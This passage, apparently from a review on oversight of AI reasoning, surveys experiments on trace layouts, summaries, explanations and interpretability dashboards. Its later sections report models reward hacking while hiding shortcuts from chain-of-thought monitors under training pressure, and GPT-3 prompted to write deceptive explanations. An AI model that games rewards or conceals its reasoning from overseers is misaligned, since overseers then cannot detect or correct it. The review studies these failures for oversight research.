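The 50 participants, recruited in university classes, each worked on school maths, logic and language puzzles, or factual questions that require combining several documents. In the error-detection task, each person checked one problem in all six layouts, some of which contained a planted mistake. The counts below come from the paper. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from those counts with Wilson's method, which treats the answers as independent.

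| Layout | Faulty traces flagged | Right step named, when the reader chose a step | Sound traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (78–99%) | 2 of 26 (2–24%) |
| Subquestions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (71–97%) | 5 of 24 (9–40%) |
| Several attempts | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (58–84%) | 13 of 104 (7–20%) |
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (41–77%) | 3 of 24 (4–31%) |
| Plan first | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (37–76%) | 5 of 26 (9–38%) |
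| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (33–71%) | 4 of 23 (7–37%) |

Step-by-step text has the best localisation, at 95.5%, and the lowest false-alarm rate, at 7.7%. Lim and colleagues describe the 20.8% false-alarm rate for subquestions as about 2.7 times as high, but this compares five false alarms with two. If the two layouts were equally prone to false alarms, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in four.

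Readers flagged between 92% and 96% of the faulty traces in every layout, with the lowest rate for step-by-step text. Combining hits and false alarms gives a d′ of about 2.6 for step-by-step text, 2.7 for direct answers and 2.1 for subquestions, each with a standard error of roughly 0.5. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the layouts differed in how well readers could tell that a trace was faulty.

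The evidence on localisation is better. The percentages leave out people who missed the fault or flagged it without choosing a step, but an overseer would want to count them. When they are included, readers found the faulty step in 21 of 24 traces with step-by-step text and 12 of 24 with a plan first. A gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred comparisons, but the six layouts allow fifteen pairwise comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would show such a gap by chance. The advantage of step-by-step text over subquestions, where readers found 19 of 26, is much less certain.

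The layouts also differed in which types of problem contained planted mistakes. The researchers planted mistakes in factual questions only for the subquestion and template layouts. Scores for those two layouts therefore mix factual questions with maths and logic, while the faulty traces in the other four contain only maths and logic. Lim and colleagues give no breakdown by problem type that would show how much this affected the scores.

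Comparing step-by-step text with the plan-first layout avoids that difficulty, but none of the 12 people who found the faulty step in the plan-first layout chose the right description of the mistake, compared with 10 of 21 for step-by-step text. Perhaps the mistakes planted in the plan-first layout were harder to classify, or appeared in both the plan and its execution. If they appeared in both, a reader could have noticed the mistake and still lost the point for naming the other step.

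Seeing the same problem six times must also have made the task easier. A student who had worked out the answer in one layout could use it to check the next, which an overseer reading a new trace cannot do. The random order of the layouts spreads this advantage among them but doesn't remove it.

### Long traces with automatic warnings

Graphs might be most useful for long reasoning traces, which can have more than a hundred steps, compared with a handful in a school maths solution. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool for such traces. It splits a trace into sentences and uses a language model to identify which earlier sentences each one depends on. It then checks factual claims with a web search and inferences with a logic solver.

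One view shows the whole trace as a line of steps, with red arcs from suspected errors to the later steps that rely on them. Another groups the steps into sections and draws the dependencies between them. The original text is available beside both views.

One student used the tool on a long subtraction problem. She selected the final answer and followed the red path back to its source, where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Another student, checking an answer about baseball statistics, noticed that the model had first given a figure with the words "but I'm not sure" and later used it as an established fact. In a long text those two passages may be far apart, and a line connecting them makes the change easier to see.

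ReasonDiag's warnings are often wrong. On 13 traces in which people had labelled the errors, it flagged 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of its flags were correct (both figures are averages over the traces). Asking GPT-5 directly whether each sentence was wrong caught only 66% of the faulty sentences, but 43% of those flags were correct. Nearly half of ReasonDiag's false flags came from earlier false flags, because a mistaken warning about one step can spread to the steps that depend on it. A red path through the graph can therefore look like strong evidence when it comes from a single mistake by the checker.

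Chen and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had used the tool on two traces. The participants rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating faulty steps, but the study doesn't report how many faults they found, and nobody did the same task with plain text. The interviews therefore show that people liked the tool, but not that it improved detection. Any improvement could also come from the warnings rather than the format, since a designer could add the warnings to plain text as red highlighting.

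Several participants complained about clutter. One said that with many crossing lines "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which." Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola found the same weakness in node-link diagrams of large, dense graphs. The problem appears in the long traces that such a tool is meant for.

### When people like the less effective format

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to the format that helped them less. On verbal puzzles, where the graph helped, people who saw it were 0.76 points less satisfied on a seven-point scale than people who read the text, and they found the task more demanding. On visual puzzles, where the graph did harm, the graph group was 0.74 points more satisfied and rated the format as more engaging and more helpful. Each person saw only one format, so these are differences between groups, and no one compared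 the two formats directly.

Readers may have given the graph low ratings on verbal puzzles partly because it showed them the model's mistakes. On these puzzles, 23% of the graph's readers linked their confidence in the display to whether the model's reasoning was right, compared with 6% on visual puzzles. One reader wrote that after noticing a mistake, they no longer trusted the model to answer correctly. People who noticed the planted errors in *Critical or Compliant?* also lost trust.

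The visual puzzles suggest the opposite process. People spent 28.2 seconds per question with the graph and 36.7 with the text, although graph readers found the task more demanding. Wang and colleagues think the neat structure made people feel they understood, and that this feeling replaced checking. The times and ratings fit this explanation, but the experiment did not measure which statements people compared with the picture.

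The gap between preference and performance is much less clear in the work of Lim and colleagues. Asked which layout was the most helpful overall, 13 people chose plan first, 11 chose step by step and 11 chose subquestions. A two-vote lead among 50 people is not a real preference. The answers to narrower questions were also mixed:

| Which layout was best for… | Step by step | Plan first | Subquestions |
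|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting incorrect steps | 16 | 6 | 9 |
| Finding where the reasoning went wrong | 10 | 5 | 13 |
| Evaluating the solution critically | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Feeling confident about whether to trust it | 4 | 16 | 15 |

Lim and colleagues write that participants rated subquestions best for both detecting and locating errors. Their counts support this for locating errors, but step-by-step text was clearly ahead for detecting them. If the plan-first layout's poor localisation score is accurate, participants overrated how much that layout helped them decide whether to trust the model. But they also recognised the layout that was best, or at least no worse than the others, for noticing mistakes.

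In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, students' ratings of the formats mostly matched their scores. Students who used the graph gave it the highest ratings for understanding and for finding errors, and they also scored highest. Those who used plain text gave it the lowest ratings and scored lowest. The main exception was that students were keenest to study maths in future with the aided text.

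Ratings of the formats agreed with performance in one experiment, conflicted with it in another and were nearly equal across formats in the third, so the format people dislike is not necessarily the better one.

### Reconciling the results

The three experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lim and colleagues did not test a graph, so their results cannot contradict the evidence in favour of graphs. The disagreement is about whether adding structure to text helps. Zhou and colleagues found that aided text beat plain text, whereas Lim and colleagues found that plain step-by-step text did at least as well as every structured layout, even though both teams used problems from the same school maths collection.

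However, the two teams added different kinds of structure. Zhou and colleagues left the solution unchanged and added colour coding and a summary to help readers move through it, while Lim and colleagues had the model write the solution with a plan or a list of subquestions. A plan or subquestions give the reader more statements to check, and the model can make mistakes in those too, so colour coding and a summary could help readers even if a plan does not. This explanation fits both results, but no experiment has yet tested the two kinds of structure together.

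Wang and colleagues use Larkin and Simon's theory to explain why the results reversed between verbal and visual puzzles. In a verbal puzzle, the reader has to check inferences, which the graph shows as lines. In a visual puzzle, the reader has to compare statements with a picture, and arranging the statements in a graph doesn't help with that. The graph and the text are therefore not computationally equivalent, and which one makes checking easier depends on the task.

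The researchers had suggested before the experiment that graphs might help less with visual puzzles, so their explanation partly predates the results, but they had not predicted that the graph would do harm. Many participants, including 27% of those who commented on the text version, asked for marks on the picture itself, which also suggests that they needed help comparing statements with shapes.

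The kind of mistake may matter as much as the kind of puzzle. Of the sampled graphs that argued for wrong answers, half drew a wrong conclusion from sound evidence, most often in verbal puzzles. Another 43% contained false evidence, especially in visual puzzles. A graph shows a bad inference as a line between two boxes, but a false statement about a shape's size sits in a box that looks like any other. If this explains the reversal, a graph might also fail on a verbal problem when the model gets a fact wrong.

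A graph should help more with missing or contradictory steps than with slips in calculation. The maths solutions could test this, because each contained a known type of mistake. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between formats for any of the nine types and took this to mean that the aided formats help with all of them. But each group had only about 31 students, who each saw one example of each type, so the difference between two formats on any one type is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The true effect could be large or zero.

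**Interface aids.** Students did well with aided text, which shows that much of the advantage credited to graphs can come from features that work without one. No condition tested a graph without these aids. If students did no better with a bare graph than with plain text, the diagram would add little, but if they did as well as with the aided graph, the aids would be unnecessary.

The graph had the same colours and folding branches in both kinds of puzzle but helped in only one, so these aids cannot explain everything that Wang and colleagues found. The graph's boxes, which showed only a few key words until opened, may even have contributed to the harm on visual puzzles. A few key words are enough to follow the outline of a logical argument, but checking a statement about a shape may require the full sentence. Readers who did not open the boxes would save time but miss details, which is consistent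 with the shorter times on visual puzzles. Records of which boxes people opened could test this explanation.

Given the small samples, the differences between text layouts in false alarms and overall preference could easily be due to chance, as could the graph's lead over aided text in the maths experiment. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 19-point gap in localisation between the graph and plain text (p < .001), or for the graph's harmful effect on visual puzzles, which was significant at the same level. The bigger doubt about the visual-puzzle result is whether it would hold for other questions, since participants saw only five with wrong answers.

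For a tool that displays short reasoning traces, the best-supported changes are to keep the problem in view, summarise its quantities and use one colour for each quantity throughout. A graph is worth adding if the likely fault is a bad inference and the full text is easy to reach. The evidence is much weaker for traces of a hundred steps, because the controlled comparisons used short solutions and puzzles, and the people who tried graphs of long traces found the links hard to follow.

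## Experiments with summaries, one-sided explanations and deceptive text

Most people who checked school maths solutions in the experiments on layout could have worked out the answers themselves. Overseers of advanced models often can't, so they depend more on the text that comes with an answer. That text may be the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, or an argument for the answer that a model wrote afterwards, and some of it may be deliberately misleading.

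### Five ways to present an answer that readers can't check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati recruited high school graduates to judge answers that the model DeepSeek R1 gave to problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had studied maths, physics and chemistry but could rarely solve the problems. Each saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and lost 25 cents of a bonus for every misjudgement.

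Five groups of 25 people took part. One saw only the answers, and another also saw R1's full reasoning traces. A third saw summaries of the traces, written by a second model in under 250 words. The fourth read a one-sided explanation, in which a model argued that the answer was correct. The fifth read a two-sided explanation, with up to 250 words for the answer and up to 250 against it.

"False trust" is the study's name for the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

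| | Accuracy | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 60.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Two-sided explanation | 60.4% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| One-sided explanation | 58.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Summary | 57.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Answer only | 53.1% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |

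The accuracies come from the paper's appendix, which matches the acceptance rates. The accuracies in the main text differ by up to 1.3 points. The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates, with "judged correct" as the response. Using "judged wrong" instead would leave sensitivity (d′) unchanged but reverse the sign of the criterion (c). The table shows c with the reversed sign, so a higher c means that people were more reluctant to reject an answer.

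Nobody did well. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, and the best groups reached about 60%.

### Does an argument against the answer help?

Palod and colleagues' figures show that people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones with the two-sided explanation, the summary or the full trace than with the bare answer, though the full trace lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by only 0.2 points. Palod and colleagues nonetheless conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, arguing that it alone had both effects.

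Sensitivity was almost the same with the full trace (0.57) as with the two-sided explanation (0.54). The two groups differed mainly in how readily they accepted answers. Readers of the two-sided explanation rejected about seven more of every hundred wrong answers than readers of the trace did, but also about seven more of every hundred right ones. When half the answers are wrong, these effects cancel out. If only one answer in a hundred were wrong and readers kept the same criterion, each extra wrong answer caught would come with about a hundred extra false alarms.

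A statistical model in the paper's appendix, which allows for differences between people and between questions, also shows no difference in accuracy between these two groups (p = .93). People shown the two-sided explanation accepted wrong answers less often, but this could be chance (p = .14).

It is uncertain whether either display is better than the bare answer. In the same statistical model, the two-sided explanation improved accuracy (p = .032), but in a direct comparison the improvement was 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. Each d′ in the table has a standard error of about 0.18, so the gap between 0.54 and 0.16 could also be due to chance.

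The evidence against the one-sided explanation is a little stronger. Its readers accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 46.9% for readers of the two-sided explanation (p = .017 in the statistical model). Kayser and colleagues found a similar effect with chest X-rays: text that always supported the AI's suggestion made people more likely to agree with that suggestion, whether or not it was right.

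An example from the paper shows why arguments on both sides may do more to make readers cautious than to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The problem asks for the value of an integral, and R1's answer is correct. The case against it lists errors that R1 could have made but didn't, such as a sign error that would have led to another of the four options. A reader who can't do the calculation can't tell these hypothetical objections from real ones, and the model that wrote them was instructed to produce objections to every answer. The two-sided explanation is still a reasonable choice where a missed fault is much worse than a false alarm, but a plain warning to be careful, which the experiment did not test, might have the same effect.

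### Summaries and full traces

The choice between a summary and a full trace matters in practice because, as Palod and colleagues note, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users something like a summary and hide the raw trace. In this experiment, d′ was higher for the trace than for the summary (0.57 against 0.39), but the difference is smaller than its standard error. People who read summaries were also less inclined to accept answers.

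The same integral is an example of what a summary can hide. R1's trace splits the calculation into small steps and includes several checks, one of them on whether the rule just used is always valid. The summary keeps the rule and the result but replaces most of the calculation with the words "After performing the necessary calculations, we find". If R1 had made a mistake there, a reader of the trace could in principle have found it, while a reader of the summary would have seen only a wrong number, stated confidently.

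Seeing the trace rather than the summary should matter most to readers who know enough to follow the steps. Among people who thought they might solve a problem given more time, accuracy was 61.7% with the trace and 51.8% with the summary. Among those who said they couldn't solve it, accuracy was nearly equal, at 58.9% and 57.0%. These results fit that expectation, but the subgroups are small and people sorted themselves into them.

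After each judgement, participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. For the one-sided explanation, 83% of responses were positive, although a different model had written it without seeing R1's reasoning. The figure was 72% for the two-sided explanation, 64% for the summary and 57% for the trace, the only text that R1 produced while working out its answer.

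Readers seem to have treated a helpful trace as a sign of a correct answer. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they did not. Helpfulness was a poor sign of correctness, since the paper's percentages imply that 45% of answers with traces rated helpful were wrong, compared with 56% of the others. However, readers rated the trace after giving their verdict, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

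### Traces rewritten for the reader

If raw traces are hard to follow and summaries leave too much out, a model could write its reasoning for the reader from the start. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, prompted Llama 3.3 70B to do this. Each step stated its goal, premises and result, so that a reader could check it without remembering the rest. Clicking on a statement highlighted the earlier ones it relied on. The model solved school maths problems about as well in this form as in ordinary step-by-step text.

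Eighty people then checked four solutions each, two of them wrong, in one form or the other:

| | Written for readers | Ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Correct verdicts | 62% | 68% |
| People who recognised at least one mistake | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |
| Mistakes those people got the model to fix | 36% | 60% |

The differences in ratings are statistically significant only by one-sided tests, which can detect an improvement but not a decline. Schröppel found no significant difference in verdicts or corrections. The fourth row may be the most important for oversight, though the paper includes it only to explain the small samples behind the fifth. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the new form may have made mistakes harder to notice, and there is no sign that it made them easier to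 notice.

Length is the most likely reason. A step that repeats all its context is easy to check on its own, but the model's output in this form was about three times as long as in the ordinary one. The mistakes may also have differed, because the model wrote a separate solution for each form.

### Sources and visible contradictions

Giving readers something outside the model's text to check it against may help more. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed each of 308 people an assistant's answers to eight factual questions. Half the answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

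| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The d′ and c values are again calculated from the acceptance rates. Negative d′ values mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The changes between rows are more informative. Explanations mostly made people more willing to accept any answer, while sources mostly made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which few of the displays in these experiments did.

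Participants opened at least one source in about 26% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When the answer they were shown was wrong, those who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. People who open sources may be more careful in general, so the sources may not explain the whole gap. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people thought aloud in front of a researcher, and they opened sources 64% of the time. Overseers may therefore check much more than usual when they know someone is watching.

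The sources came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and the researchers found them to be real and mostly accurate. The sources an overseer sees may be less reliable. Several participants said that just seeing links made an answer more credible, so invented or irrelevant links could mislead people.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One gave Brazil's share of South America's population as more than two-thirds, but also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which make the share roughly half. Even when the explanation contained a contradiction, people accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 83.3% when it did not. The contradictions were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to this gap.

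Contradictions like this are useful to an overseer, and editing can easily remove them. A summary that kept the claim about two-thirds but dropped the population figures would read better, but any error in it would be harder to notice. Kim and colleagues instead suggest detecting contradictions automatically and highlighting them.

### Explanations written to deceive

The wrong explanations discussed so far were mostly by-products of wrong answers, but in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) produced misleading ones on purpose. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a false headline and had it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because", or gave it a true headline and had it explain why the headline was false. They then selected the most relevant and least repetitive explanations.

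The study reports 11,780 ratings of headlines from 589 people. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict and could then change their rating. Some people saw only the verdict and others also saw an explanation. Everyone got a mix of honest and deceptive feedback.

A deceptive verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72, less than half the effect of the verdict alone in each case.

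Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues, who did not plan this comparison in advance, suggest this is because false claims are more novel and surprising. The rating scale may also explain the difference. If people's first ratings already leaned the right way, an honest explanation had little room to move them further, while a deceptive one could move them across most of the scale.

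One might hope that readers who check the logic of an explanation would be safe. An argument is logically valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are. Here are two invented arguments that dolphins are fish:

| | Argument | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Every animal that lives in the sea is a fish, and dolphins live in the sea | The first premise is false |
| Invalid | Many fish live in the sea, and dolphins live in the sea | The conclusion doesn't follow |

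A reader who checks only the logic will reject the second argument and accept the first. In the experiment, invalid explanations left belief in false headlines 0.35 points lower than valid ones did (p = .02), about as much as adding an explanation had raised it. Invalid logic did not protect readers from being misled about true headlines. Invalid explanations lowered belief in those headlines slightly more than valid ones did, though this could be chance (p = .13).

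Danry and colleagues also found no significant link between people's reasoning skill and how far the deceptive feedback swayed them. They measured reasoning with only three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer, so they could have missed a modest benefit. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they overestimated what they knew.

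GPT-3 is many generations behind current models. A stronger model should make fewer logical errors when it argues for a falsehood, leaving readers fewer of the clues that helped them here. The experiment shows that deceptive text misleads readers, but it included no pictures or diagrams, so it doesn't show whether text misleads them more than a deceptive chart would.

### When the model under inspection writes the text

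Researchers make a chart by choosing a procedure, running it on the model's activations or inputs, and plotting the result. The procedure may be bad, as with heatmaps that look the same for trained and untrained networks, but the chart is not something the model outputs. A reasoning trace is part of the model's output. If the training reward depends on what the trace contains, training will favour traces that earn reward, which may not be the most informative ones.

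Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for *reward hacking* was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that works only on the test cases. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of it in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

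An overseer who tracked only the written reasoning would have seen open discussion of shortcuts fall by more than half and might have concluded that the training was working. Even an overseer who flagged every shortcut the model mentioned would have seen their hit rate fall from about 89% to 64%. Changing the layout could not have helped, because the shortcuts they missed were not in the text.

In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the grading process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although this was one small run and larger models may respond differently. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

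OpenAI had reported much the same pattern in 2025. *CoT Monitoring* found that mild pressure on the reasoning made agents more capable and better behaved, but strong pressure taught them to hide their intentions while they kept taking shortcuts. The problem is hard to spot in time because the early results look good.

A later paper, *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, proposes that training damages a model's chain of thought when rewards conflict with what the model needs to write down to solve the task. In one test, a model had to keep track of a series of coin flips while a penalty discouraged long reasoning. It switched to abbreviations that readers could no longer interpret with confidence. The penalty had nothing to do with honesty, so a chain of thought can become uninformative without anything resembling an intention to deceive.

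Training may make a model's reasoning trace less informative even if it never penalizes the trace directly. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes how a penalty on the final answer can also affect the reasoning. A model writes its answer after its reasoning, and harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking answer more likely, so training can reinforce both.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward calculation while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The same error affected two earlier models, and nobody noticed for a long time. Overseers therefore can't assume that the traces are as candid as they would have been without this exposure, though the exposure doesn't prove that the traces became misleading.

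In all these cases, who or what produced the content matters more than its format. The sources in the experiment by Kim and colleagues were also text, but they could contradict the assistant because it hadn't written them. Charts of activations could in principle develop the same problem if a developer rewarded a model for how its charts looked. Google could count the silent shortcuts only because it had examined the solutions as well as the reasoning.

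## How researchers use feature dashboards and attribution graphs

An overseer who can't rely on a model's account of itself can look at its activations instead. Researchers mostly read activations through feature dashboards and attribution graphs. Both depend on many decisions that the finished display doesn't show.

### How a dashboard is made

Most current dashboards describe features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines an autoencoder that turns the 3,584 numbers at one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B into 16,384 features. Training doesn't give these features names, so someone has to work out what each one responds to.

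To label a feature, researchers run a large collection of texts through the model, record how strongly the feature fires on each word, and list the texts where it fires most. A person or a language model then looks for what those texts have in common. If the feature fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the label might be "mathematics". *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, follows these steps but treats its labels only as brief aids to the reader. It uses the labels on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature dashboards, only as a cross-check.

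Suppose a dashboard labels a feature "harmful requests" and shows ten requests for help with crimes that activate it. The dashboard doesn't show texts that activate the feature weakly, harmful requests that don't activate it, or other labels that would fit the same ten texts, such as "questions about chemicals". The harmful requests that the feature misses matter most to an overseer who uses it as an alarm.

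### A neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that the examples that most activate a neuron can badly mislead. They studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs in a collection of Quora questions, began with dates in Wikipedia, and described people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase in novels. A dashboard showing any one of these lists would have looked convincing. The team found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four text collections.

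Two annotators also looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the team had chosen each set. A set contained either the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in BERT's activations, or sentences picked at random.

| How the sentences were chosen | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 20 | 2 | 3 |
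| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| At random | 29 | 4 | 11 | 14 |

The random directions serve as controls, like the fake plots in a line-up test. There was no reason to think they represented anything, yet their top sentences looked as meaningful as those of real neurons. A coherent set of top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents one concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours. Each text collection also occupies its own region, so the same direction picks out a different group of neighbours in each collection.

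The last row shows that, averaged over the two annotators, a single reader saw a pattern in about a third of the random sets. Anyone who labels features alone therefore risks seeing patterns that aren't there.

Researchers train sparse autoencoders to find directions that are rarely active, partly to avoid neurons with several meanings. The BERT result is therefore a reason to test modern feature labels, but it doesn't show how often they fail.

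### Whether labels hold outside the top examples

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested whether features still have a recognisable meaning when they activate less strongly. The reader sees five short texts, four of which activate a feature about equally strongly, and has to pick the one that doesn't activate it. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 56 features from a small language model, the researchers, who served as the readers, were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time when the four texts came from the strongest activations. The weaker activations usually still had a recognisable meaning, but a dashboard of top examples shows the feature where it is easiest to understand. The readers had no labels, so a few well-chosen examples may be enough to convey what a feature means.

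In a harder version, all five texts activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. When four texts came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest tenth, the language model Llama 3.1 70B picked out the odd one 51% of the time. If strong and weak activations meant the same thing, it should have done little better than the 20% expected from guessing.

Finding texts that should activate a feature but don't requires a different test. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and checked whether the feature fired on the new texts. Among 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. Poor imitations don't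 explain these failures. Human judges who didn't know where each text came from rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

About 6% of these apparently clear features were therefore unreliable alarms, although their dashboards would have looked excellent. The share could be higher among other features, because the team had excluded those that rarely activated or that stopped activating when the team shortened the text. Tian and colleagues also noticed in early trials that when they gave the language model a feature's automated label, the new texts it wrote were less likely to activate the feature. They think some labels were too broad, which would make those labels a worse guide than the examples they summarised.

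*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two Neuronpedia labels that failed completely. One label was "third-person singular verbs", but the feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper uses these cases to demonstrate a better labelling method, so they don't indicate how common such failures are.

### Three experts and 16,384 features

In the DECODE study, three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours checking the labels of the 16,384 Gemma features. Each made between 138 and 168 judgements, and a classifier extended these to the remaining features. Depending on the session, 45% to 51% of features were rated as well explained. That range is only a rough estimate because it comes almost entirely from the classifier, whose labels matched a reference set that the team built later much less closely than the experts' own labels did.

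The reference set is more useful for comparing people with automatic scores. It contains 233 features, which one of the authors labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Rules based on automatic scores correctly identified only 10% of the noisy features, which fire on unrelated texts, and misclassified 58% of them as well explained. Experts identified 67–87% of the noisy features, depending on the session. But they recognised only 55–75% of the features that really were well explained, compared with 84% for the rules. Some of the experts' advantage may therefore come from being more suspicious.

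Kim and colleagues also watched how the experts worked. In one case, a feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", while another fired on "state". Each looked sensible on its own page, but when an expert saw their examples one above the other, it became clear that the first feature covered the prefix with an arbitrary exception for "state".

The other observation concerns one expert who read the machine-written summaries before the example texts. One feature's summary was just the word "missing", so the expert looked for that idea in the examples, found few matches and rejected the explanation. On a later look, the expert noticed that the examples expressed absence in other words, such as "citation omitted", and accepted it. The same expert reversed two more judgements in this way, while the other two experts, who read the examples first, had no such reversals.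 Reading the label first made this expert too strict, although one might expect it to make readers too accepting. Because only one person was affected, this is a reason to run an experiment rather than an established finding.

### How an attribution graph is made

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind Anthropic's attribution graphs. In one example, an 18-layer research model completes the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The analyst has already chosen which prompt to study and which output word to explain.

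A language model has attention layers and MLP layers, and the MLPs process the information at each position in the text. The team chooses how many features a cross-layer transcoder may have and how strongly to limit the number active at once, then trains it to imitate the MLPs using those features. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. With ten million features, this model's most likely next word matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test excluded words that the original model predicted easily or got wrong.

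For a single prompt, the team adds error terms and holds the attention patterns fixed to remove the remaining difference between the two models' outputs. The outputs then match by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the models work the same way.

**Features and arrows.** The graph has nodes for the active features, the words of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of the arrow from a source *s* to a target *t* is

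$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a* is how active the source is and *w* is the strength of the connection. If a feature for "Digital" has an activity of 2 and its connection to a feature for saying "D" has a weight of 0.5, the arrow has a strength of 1 (these numbers are invented). The arrows into a feature add up to its total input.

**Pruning.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software keeps only the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. It ignores the signs of the arrows, rescales them so that those entering each node add up to 1, and puts them in a matrix *A*. The influence along paths of every length is then

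$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The first term covers direct arrows, the second covers two-step paths, and so on. If Austin gets 60% of its input from Texas, and Texas gets 50% of its input from Dallas, the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

The analyst chooses the threshold for pruning nodes from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues report results at four thresholds for another acronym prompt. Completeness is roughly the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from errors or deleted nodes.

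| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

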